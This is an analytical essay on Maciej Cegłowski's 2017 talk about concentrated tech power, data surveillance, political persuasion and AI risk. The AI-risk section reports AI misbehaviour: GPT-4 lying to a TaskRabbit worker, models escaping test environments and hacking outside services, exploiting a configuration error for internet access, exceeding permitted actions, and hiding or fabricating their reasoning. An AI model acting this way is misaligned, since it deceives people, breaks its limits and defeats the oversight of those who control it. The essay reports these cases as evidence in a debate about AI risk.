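# Maciej Cegłowski's 2017 talk "Notes from an Emergency"

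## The talk and its case against concentrated tech power

*Notes from an Emergency* (2017) is a talk by the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski about the political power of the American internet companies. He gave it on 10 May 2017 at re:publica, a conference in Berlin, six months after Donald Trump first won the US presidency. The emergency of the title is the rise in Europe and America of an ethnic nationalism that uses online tools skilfully. Cegłowski told his European audience that a handful of American companies had built those tools, that nobody held the companies to account, and that Europe had the best chance of doing so.

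Cegłowski was born in Warsaw and came to the United States at six. He worked as a programmer at Yahoo and in 2009 set up Pinboard, a site where people save links to web pages. Users pay for the service and see no advertising, and in 2016 Cegłowski was still its only full-time employee. Between 2013 and 2017 he gave a series of talks criticising the web industry, usually for relying on advertising as its main source of income, because advertising rewards companies for watching their users. He often compared the data they collected to the archives of the communist secret police.

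### From the election to Berlin

After the election Cegłowski founded Tech Solidarity, a group to organise tech workers politically. The group's first meeting was in late November 2016 at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company, according to the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the messaging company Slack, left the meeting wondering how workers could influence their employers, and she drafted the "Never Again" pledge with several others. Trump had promised a database of Muslims during the campaign, and the signatories refused to build a database of people by religion or to help with mass deportations. They also pledged to argue inside their companies against practices that make such targeting easy.

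The pledge came out on 13 December with more than 100 names, according to Fortune (2016), and had nearly 3,000 when it closed. The day after its release, executives from ten large companies, including Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, met Trump at Trump Tower. Within days, Apple, Google and Uber had each said they would not help build a registry.

In his notes on the group's first New York meeting, Cegłowski (2016) admitted that the pledge had little practical force, since anyone could keep a list of America's three million Muslims in a spreadsheet, and Facebook's data already came close to being such a list. He valued the pledge as a first step towards collective action. He wrote that the companies' managers "will bend to Trump, and they will bend to us."

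In January 2017, Trump signed an order banning immigration from seven Muslim-majority countries. On 30 January, about 2,000 employees of Google and its parent company walked out of at least eight offices, as McGirt (2017) reported in *Google Marches Again*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive Sundar Pichai both addressed the crowd at headquarters, so the walkout was hardly a protest against management. Still, Cegłowski concluded from it that management gave way whenever employees pushed. Then the courts blocked the worst of the ban and the employees went back to work. He told the Berlin audience that a rally he had called in San Francisco, apparently for May Day, had drawn 13 people, and that a woman had written afterwards to suggest holding the next one on a weekend. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Tech Solidarity* (2021) lists the group among dead projects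 and calls it a failed attempt.

Cegłowski ran out of time on stage. In the machine transcript of TIB's video, *Notes from an Emergency*, he says that his time is up and the audience will have to guess at his solutions, then covers them in a few sentences. The written version, which he published a week later, explains them more fully.

Several terms in the talk need defining. Behavioural data are records of what people do on a device or service, such as their clicks, searches, locations and pauses, rather than information they knowingly provide. In behavioural advertising, companies use these records to choose advertisements for each person. Contextual advertising depends only on the content of the page and needs no record of the reader. Behavioural data are also used in machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to make predictions or choices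 without a rule written for each case. In microtargeting, a political campaign sends different messages to small groups or individuals based on data held about them.

Cegłowski thinks that this combination of data and software endangers democracy. He wants Europe to adopt rules that include a retention limit, a legal maximum on how long a company may keep a given kind of data. He also mocks the industry's leaders for their interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future) while their own products need attention. These arguments all depend on his claim about who holds power over the internet.

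### Five companies

Cegłowski begins with Europe's dependence on American tech companies. Facebook had 349 million monthly users there, Google had about 94% of the German search market, and most of the European social networks that had competed with American ones were dead or dying. As a result, companies under Trump's jurisdiction held Europeans' data. Cegłowski said the National Security Agency would have to go to court to spy on him, an American, but could spy on his audience whenever it liked. This slightly overstates the agency's freedom, since a court reviews its general procedures each year, but American law does let it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant.

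Cegłowski found Europe's passivity odd because Europe protects other things it considers vital. Its governments created Airbus when American manufacturers were about to drive their rivals out of business, and they subsidise farms as much for security and identity as for food. But on the internet, he said, they "ceded the ground entirely to American corporations".

Cegłowski saw power concentrated in five companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, with a combined market value of just under $3 trillion. He described a set of overlapping duopolies. Google's Android ran on 82% of smartphones and Apple's iOS on the other 18%. Google and Facebook took more than half of an online advertising market worth over $70 billion a year, and all of its growth. Windows outnumbered Apple's desktop system by about nine to one. In *Build a Better Monster* (2017), a talk he gave in Philadelphia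 three weeks earlier and published on his site Idle Words, he remarked that there was more competition among petrol stations.

For cloud computing, the renting of computers and storage over the internet, Cegłowski gave figures of 57% for Amazon, 34% for Microsoft and 15% for Google. These add up to 106% because they measure the share of businesses that use each provider, and a business that rents from both Amazon and Microsoft counts twice. The 57% therefore does not mean that Amazon had more than half the market. By share of spending, a common estimate for 2025 is about 30% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google. The three companies still dominate, but by less than a listener might assume from the talk's figures.

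The five companies are now worth about $16.3 trillion together, more than five times the 2017 figure, based on the prices listed in TickerLeague's *Top Companies by Market Cap*. AlphaSense's *Largest Companies by Market Cap in 2026* puts four of them, excluding Facebook's parent Meta, at $15.7 trillion. Apple alone briefly reached $5 trillion in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Apple hits $5tn by sitting out the AI spending race*. Share prices are a loose guide to power because they measure what investors expect, and the whole market has risen too. As a relative measure, PwC calculates that the "Magnificent Seven", these five plus the chipmaker Nvidia and the carmaker Tesla, make up 37% of the value of the world's hundred largest listed companies.

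Europe's dependence has changed much less, mostly because it had little room to grow. Facebook had a little over 400 million monthly users in Europe at the end of 2023, and Google's share of German search was around 90% in 2025.

### The feudal internet

Cegłowski argues that tech power is concentrated in so few companies partly because of network effects, which make a social network more useful to each member as others join. But he thinks much of the concentration comes from security, and here he borrows an idea from the American security expert Bruce Schneier.

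Schneier (2012), in *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism*, described how companies took over the job of looking after users' computers. Users used to buy their own antivirus software and firewalls. Then manufacturers began selling phones and e-readers that they control more closely than the owner does, and online services began keeping people's mail and photographs on company machines. In both cases the user gives up control and trusts the company for protection, as a vassal trusted a lord. Schneier's second essay on the theme, *You Have No Control Over Security on the Feudal Internet*, named this arrangement; IndieWeb's entry *feudal internet* dates it to June 2013. In that essay he complained that he could not inspect the security of his own Gmail account, and that users who want to leave Facebook will struggle to take their data with them. Medieval lords eventually acquired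 duties as well as rights, but internet companies have few duties, and Schneier expected only governments to impose them.

Cegłowski adds that all of the five except Apple have made surveillance of their users central to their business. He argues that people go to these companies for safety, and the companies then press them to share more about their lives, which makes users more vulnerable if the protection ever fails.

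The security argument is persuasive for email and online storage, because a person or small firm running its own mail server faces spam and break-ins alone. It works badly for search and social networks. Hardly anyone chooses a search engine for protection, and people joined Facebook because their friends were on it. Security explains why users stay with a large company better than it explains why there are only five to choose from.

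### Answerable to whom?

Cegłowski went through the groups that might hold a large tech company accountable and gave a reason why each couldn't. Customers could not boycott Google without giving up much of modern life. Shareholders could not outvote the founders of Google or Facebook. Newspapers depended on the two companies to reach readers, so he doubted they would criticise the companies for long. Governments outside the United States and the European Union had no leverage over them, he said, and the last two American administrations had barely tried to restrain them. Only the EU had made a serious attempt at regulation. That left the companies' own employees, so he had spent the winter trying to organise them.

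The point about shareholders is right for the two companies he names, whose founders own special shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg still controlled about 60% of Meta's votes in 2025 while owning a far smaller part of the company. But Apple, Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, so the argument covers only two of the five companies. The prediction about the press has held up worst, since newspapers were highly critical of Facebook from 2018 onwards.

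Cegłowski describes the result for Europeans as a kind of colonial rule. Decisions about software that affects billions of people come at best from "idealistic young people in California" and at worst from an algorithm that nobody understands. Facebook had one manager to deal with every publisher in Germany, and Denmark had appointed an ambassador to the technology companies, as it would to a foreign power. He said Americans, who had once fought a war of independence over decisions made by strangers across an ocean, were now "returning the favor" by making such decisions for Europeans.

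He has a similar complaint about money. Living standards in Poland more than doubled between 1990 and 2010 despite corruption, whereas in California he saw homeless encampments across the street from Facebook's headquarters. The twenty richest people in technology together owned half a trillion dollars, and Apple kept a quarter of a trillion offshore, out of reach of American tax. The EU's highest court eventually held Apple to account on tax, confirming in September 2024 that it owed Ireland €13 billion.

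Cegłowski concedes that it is sometimes good for these companies to defy governments. Facebook should not, for example, give Bahrain or the Poland of 2017 the names of people organising a protest. So anyone calling for accountability has to say to whom the companies should be accountable, and a company that obeyed every state would be worse than one that obeyed none. He wants to give a say to the people whose lives go online, which is appealing, but apart from EU regulation he does not describe how that would work.

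### The case for the companies

Defenders of the companies can point out that people chose them. Search, email and maps are free and very good. A German who dislikes Google can switch to another search engine in seconds, but few do. The European social networks that Cegłowski mourns lost to products that people liked better. Even he grants that Google writes better software than Microsoft did in its early days.

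Scale also improves security. Schneier says that giving up control is largely a good thing for the average user, because the big providers back up data, install updates and keep out malware better than that user would. Cegłowski partly agrees. He says that if anyone can defend large collections of data, it will be by spending millions on the best people, and splitting Google into twenty companies might produce twenty badly guarded collections. But he argues that larger collections attract more skilled thieves, and that a breach, when it comes, will be a disaster.

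Another argument against intervention is that dominance in technology is real but temporary, and that a regulator who steps in will mostly protect whichever company is ahead. By Cegłowski's own account, the great fear in 1998 was that Microsoft would control the whole internet. Google and Apple later took the smartphone market without anyone breaking Microsoft up.

American judges have now tested parts of this, with mixed results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers, including $26 billion in 2021. These payments weaken the claim that users simply chose Google, although Mehta also accepted that its search engine was the best. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for technology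 that websites use to sell advertising space. But in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's case against Meta, holding that the government had not shown that Meta currently had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. When Cegłowski spoke, a few months before TikTok launched internationally, Facebook and LinkedIn were by his count the only large social networks outside China and Russia.

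The courts have largely confirmed Cegłowski's claim that Google is a monopoly, though for a reason he never mentions. That reason affects the remedy. If people cluster around large companies because they need protection, breaking one up would only send them looking for another protector. But if Google keeps its dominance partly by paying for default placement, a judge can restrict the payments, and in September 2025 Judge Mehta barred exclusive deals for such placement. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search.

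Those chatbots, and the chips behind them, are the best recent evidence that leading tech companies can lose their place. Nvidia, which does not appear in the talk, became the world's most valuable company in July 2025, according to Global Finance's *World's Largest Companies In 2026*. OpenAI, which Cegłowski dismissed in 2017 as a religious cult with a billion dollars, released ChatGPT five years later and gave Google its first serious rival in years as a place to ask questions. Yet the newcomers depend heavily on the old five. Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's early growth and owns a large stake in it. Amazon and Google have each put billions into Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and rent it the computers it runs on. The change is even smaller for the talk's Berlin audience, because Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in California, and a German who gives up Google for ChatGPT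 still relies on a company from the country Cegłowski was worried about.

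## Whether stored data and machine learning endanger democracy

Cegłowski says that the data these companies hold is dangerous whatever they intend, because thieves or governments can take it. He also says that software trained on people's behaviour sways their votes as well as their purchases. Events since 2017 mostly support the first claim. Most experiments with advertising go against the second, but the results for feeds and chatbots are less settled.

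### Theft

Cegłowski had made the first claim before Trump's election. In remarks published on Idle Words as *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), he compared personal data to dead wood piling up in a forest. Even someone who trusts every company collecting data today, he said, should expect the data to be "stolen or bought by people who scare you". In Berlin he added that attackers may have the advantage over defenders, and that good security might only delay a theft, because a growing store of data attracts better thieves.

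Cegłowski gave examples of data breaches in written testimony to a US Senate committee, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2019). Thieves compromised 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, and the credit-reporting company Equifax exposed data on 147 million Americans in 2017. He also wrote that the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' files, lost the records of over four million people in 2015. That figure is too low, because the intruders also took background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China for that theft, and in 2020 prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax theft.

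These cases show that foreign governments want such data. They are weaker evidence that attackers have the advantage over defenders, since Equifax had left a known flaw unpatched for two months after a fix came out. Cegłowski says that all five big companies have had breaches too, but nobody is known to have stolen all the behavioural data held by Google or Facebook. In the closest case, in 2018, attackers took recent searches and check-ins from 14 million of Facebook's more than two billion users.

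AI is now making attacks cheaper. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Its testers had the models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The first model to complete an earlier simulated attack by the institute did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

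According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders can also use such models to find security holes before attackers do. Still, Cegłowski assumed that only an exceptional thief could break into a well-guarded data store, and that kind of skill is becoming easier to obtain. Small organisations will probably suffer most, which would push more people towards the large companies whose protection he distrusted.

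### Government demands

A government can get people's data without breaking in, by ordering a company to hand it over, buying it, or inheriting what an earlier government collected. In 2016 Cegłowski imagined how the United States might carry out Trump's promise to deport eleven million people. The FBI would demand Facebook's records on every user born abroad, and phone tracking would lead police to people in hiding. He thought the public might well support this, and he most feared surveillance turned "against a despised minority, in a democratic country".

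Parts of this have happened since Trump returned to office in 2025. That September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency, bought access to a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones using location data from ordinary apps and advertising networks. Police normally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have argued that they don't need one for data that is sold commercially. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas seeking the names behind accounts that criticised or tracked ICE. No judge has to approve these subpoenas, and Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them.

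The largest transfers came from the government's own files. In August 2025 the tax authority gave ICE about 47,000 addresses after a request covering 1.28 million people, and in November a federal judge found that the disclosure had broken tax-privacy law. Another agreement opened the records of 79 million people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, though a court later narrowed it. Cegłowski was right that a government will use stored data for purposes that the people who supplied it never agreed to. But nobody has documented the mass demand to Facebook that he imagined, and rules for technology companies would not have protected tax and health records.

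Foreigners abroad are more exposed. American agencies had about 106,000 foreign targets under their main warrantless surveillance law in 2016 and about 292,000 in 2024. The agencies are far from targeting everyone in Cegłowski's audience, and since July 2023 Europeans have been able to complain to a special American review court. But that right depends on a presidential order, which a president could withdraw. Keeping the data in Europe doesn't solve the problem either. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

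In Berlin, Cegłowski called both the tech companies' leaders and the American government "chuckleheads" and asked what would happen when they joined forces. In January 2025, the heads of Meta, Amazon, Google and Apple attended Trump's second inauguration as prominent guests. That October, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the US attorney general demanded it. Apple was still complying with a particular request rather than working with the government on a joint project, but in 2016 it and Google had publicly refused to help with a Muslim registry.

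Cegłowski pointed the Senate to Xinjiang, in western China, as a fully developed example. The authorities there feed people's phone locations, electricity use and spending into a system that sorts suspects into 36 categories. He said this used the same commercial technology that gets Americans to click on ads. The comparison is stretched, because the Chinese state collects much of the data itself, at police checkpoints and in compulsory inspections, and can detain people without trial.

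### The pandemic exception

In March 2020 Cegłowski asked the American government for a surveillance program very like what he had warned against. *We Need A Massive Surveillance Program* (2020) proposed pooling the location data that companies already held, so that health officials could find everyone who had been near an infected person and tell them to stay at home. People could opt out only by giving up their phones. The database would run for a fixed time and only for this purpose, and the law creating it would also have to give people lasting protection from commercial tracking. He worried that the emergency measure would become permanent, as others had after the attacks of 2001, and admitted that "the worst people are in power right now".

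The essay is consistent with his account of the danger, since it also assumes that a detailed record of people's movements exists and that a government could quickly put it to use. It is harder to reconcile with his remedies. In Berlin he had asked for a ban on transferring behavioural data, but this plan required transferring an enormous amount of it to an administration he distrusted. The thirty-day retention limit he had proposed would not have been an obstacle, since tracing needs only about two weeks of history. He defended the plan by arguing that Americans had given up this liberty long ago, and that it would be shameful to use the data to sell soap but not to save lives.

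The United States never built the database. Apple and Google released a system in which each phone kept its own list of nearby phones, which provided some of the benefit without a central database. Singapore's experience supports his worry about emergency powers. Its government had promised to use data from its tracing app only for tracing, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

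### From clicks to votes

Cegłowski's second claim depends on a mechanism that he described most fully in his April 2017 talk in Philadelphia, published on Idle Words. Companies train their software to predict what each person will click, share or watch, then show more of it. People interested in politics respond more when something provokes them, so the software learns to provoke them even though nobody tells it to favour extreme politics. When he tried this on YouTube, he got from a news report about a clash between demonstrators to a conspiracy site predicting war with North Korea within five clicks on recommended links, while cute animal videos led only to more of the same. He added that because everyone sees a different feed, outsiders struggle to trace what a campaign is telling people.

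In the same talk he said that online advertising "isn't targeted all that well". The bank Chase had stopped advertising on 95% of the websites it used and seen no measurable difference. Yet three weeks later he told an audience in Berlin that the algorithms "work just as well in politics as in commerce". He had noticed that the companies invite regulation if they say their tools sway voters, and give advertisers a reason to spend elsewhere if they deny it. His own argument has a similar problem, because if targeting works poorly, there is less reason to fear its use in politics.

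The advertisements can be judged separately from the feed around them. A feed can be very good at holding people's attention even if the advertisements in it change few minds. An advertisement can also work without changing minds, by getting supporters to vote or opponents to stay at home. The evidence differs for attention, persuasion and turnout.

### Advertising and persuasion

The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz that some of their friends had taken. In April 2017 Cegłowski said that campaigns had used microtargeting "to great effect" in both the Brexit vote and the US election. After a three-year investigation, the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond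 some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party. The firm's methods were mostly standard, and its own staff had doubts about its claims. Another company, AggregateIQ, did place targeted Facebook advertisements for the Vote Leave campaign, but the regulator, which was investigating possible breaches of data law, did not measure whether the advertisements changed votes.

The effects of campaigning have been small where researchers have measured them. In 2017, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated from 49 field experiments that American campaigns had an average persuasive effect of zero in general elections. Campaigns did persuade people in contests without party labels, such as state referendums, so the result is a poor guide to Brexit. In another set of experiments, cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), campaign advertisements moved vote choice by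 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. In a study of about 63,000 Facebook and Instagram users, researchers working with Meta hid political advertisements from some users for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

Targeting seems to help in commerce. In 2017 psychologists reported up to 50% more purchases when they matched advertisements to personality traits inferred from people's Facebook likes. In politics, Ben Tappin and colleagues found in 2023 that choosing a message for each person could beat other strategies by 70% or more. But most of the advantage appeared on only one of the two issues they tested, and using more than one fact about each person added nothing. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages tailored to individuals were not much more persuasive than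 a generic message. If one fact is enough, a campaign can often get it from public voter records without buying anyone's browsing history.

### Turnout and the feed

There is better evidence that online messages affect who votes. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers estimated that this produced 340,000 extra votes. In a 2020 experiment covering two million voters in five states, a Democratic group spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Trump. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

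Effects this small can still matter, because Trump won the 2016 election by about 78,000 votes across three states. Opposing campaigns usually cancel out some of each other's work, but Facebook's reminder is more worrying because no rival campaign could have matched it. The company could have shown the reminder only to supporters of one party, and outsiders might never have known.

Cegłowski was mainly concerned about how social media sites rank the feed. During the 2020 election, Meta let academics change what consenting users saw. In one experiment, with about 45,000 people on Facebook and Instagram, some users got a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the sites, which confirms that ranking holds attention, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Reducing posts from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third did not measurably change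 attitudes either. Critics later pointed out that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place at the time, so the normal feed may have contained less of it than usual. A three-month experiment also can't show the effects of using the normal feed for years.

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found that the way a feed ranks posts can affect users' political attitudes. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile political posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved some of their political views to the right. Switching the ranking off did not move people back, apparently because they had started following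 conservative activists and continued to see their posts.

The YouTube part of the argument has held up less well. Researchers who tracked the viewing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020 found that YouTube rarely recommended extreme channels to people who did not already follow similar ones. But the company had changed its recommendations in 2019, so Cegłowski may have been right about YouTube in 2017.

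### Chatbots

Chatbots are much more persuasive than political advertisements. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

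In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that in text conversations about British policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another trial, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

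The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Persuading people with a lot of information is a different danger from the one Cegłowski described, because it doesn't require any record of their past behaviour.

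The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations can also move people to act, but that the effect on donations to Save the Children had disappeared about four and a half months later.

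Participants in these studies agreed to have the conversation, whereas Cegłowski feared influence that people do not notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one policy over eight weeks, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could attempt covert persuasion on many subjects for years.

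Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics. People have little reason to spend 15 minutes debating a campaign's chatbot unless someone pays them. But campaigns have only begun to try. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that some campaigns experimented with AI text messages in the 2026 US midterms, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The lack of visible cases is also weak evidence if Cegłowski was right that private messages are hard to trace.

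Cegłowski's worry about who controls the software applies more clearly to chatbots than his worry about stored data does. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports that models had no detectable effect on people's views when they only gave information, but a large effect when researchers told them to argue for a side. A company that runs a popular chatbot can give it such an instruction for every user at once, without holding data on any of them.

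## Whether fear of future AI distracts from present harms

Cegłowski mentioned OpenAI only once in the Berlin talk. He called it "a religious cult thinly disguised as a research institution" and said it had received $1 billion to prevent a robot rebellion. He was discussing what the industry's leaders planned to do with their profits, plans he summed up as "rocket ships and immortality".

Jeff Bezos was selling $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund his rocket company, Blue Origin, and Elon Musk wanted to reach Mars. Calico, which Google had set up to study ageing, had $1.5 billion, and Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, had put $370 million into similar research. Other leaders were preparing for catastrophe. The investor Peter Thiel had a retreat in New Zealand, and Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept gold in Big Sur, California. Altman had told the New Yorker in 2016 that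 he also had guns, antibiotics and gas masks.

Cegłowski wanted the industry to start with nuclear war and climate change, the two existential risks he considered "indisputably real". He also wanted ethical limits on the ordinary AI that companies were already putting into people's lives. Nuclear war and climate change are certainly real dangers, but whether either could end humanity is open to dispute. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10 for AI. These are his own judgements, and they can't be checked against past cases. Even so, someone can take all three risks seriously and, unlike Cegłowski, put AI first.

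The $1 billion was the amount OpenAI's backers had pledged when it launched as a non-profit in December 2015, and OpenAI said then that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In 2024, OpenAI said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Cegłowski's figure of $4 billion for Google's yearly losses on "moon shots" is more accurate, since the division lost about $3.6 billion in 2016. But the division also sold thermostats and broadband and was developing self-driving cars. The leaders were spending less on the far future than his audience probably assumed.

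In this passage, Cegłowski claims that advanced AI is a fantasy, that worrying about it takes attention from present harms, and that the people who worry are avoiding messier problems.

### Is advanced AI a fantasy?

Cegłowski had already discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, in a 2016 talk. He found the fear of it "somewhat silly", according to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), and called it "Religion 2.0". He argued that intelligence does not bring power by itself, since even Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also compared AI risk to string theory, as something fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment".

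Three months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argued that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to deal with the cat. Something like this happened in 2023, when GPT-4, with help from its testers, claimed to have poor eyesight and got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out software.

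Cegłowski had also argued that a superintelligence might be lazy, citing a brilliant roommate who did little but play video games. MIRI answered that companies make money from systems that solve more problems more quickly, so nobody should expect such systems to have limited ambitions by default.

Events in 2026 fit that answer. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they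 found previously unknown flaws. It also barred internet access before training resumed. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour during internal use.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra that September. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An AI that exceeds its limits to finish a task is far from a robot rebellion, but it is even further from the idle roommate. Researchers can now run experiments on at least part of the danger that Cegłowski thought could not be tested.

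The strongest models are not public. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and Mills also reported that no internal model yet surpasses people in virtually every field. But an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years.

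Some writers still call superintelligence a fantasy. Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible. He dismisses the idea that AI models will design ever better successors, which he says futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more careful sceptical case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers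 rejected the resulting papers.

Narayanan made a related point about a chart Anthropic uses to track how much of its own research AI has automated. He wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers and their output has risen only moderately. He expects people to keep doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task. But he thinks control could break down if AI ran the whole research process without people, and he wants regulators to concentrate on that.

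The disagreement has therefore moved from whether powerful AI is possible to how fast it will change the world. Williams (2026) separates the two questions in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, and says it would be wrong to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans. Cegłowski was wrong about the direction of AI, but his opponents have yet to prove their claims about its speed. MIRI listed five of its beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's view. One was that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years", but nobody has yet reported a loop that fast.

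### Does the worry take attention from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They were worried about public debate, while Cegłowski was more worried about talent, which he thought the industry was wasting on "fantasy role play". Evidence about whether fear of future AI distracts public debate does not settle whether it wastes talent, or vice versa.

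MIRI had replied that attention to one danger would probably draw attention to related ones. It added that people lose far more by starting late on a hard problem than by starting early on one that turns out to be easy.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short opening text. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was in the next ten years, or how serious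 it would be.

The survival headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was too small to be reliable. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

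In the second experiment, however, people who saw the survival headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

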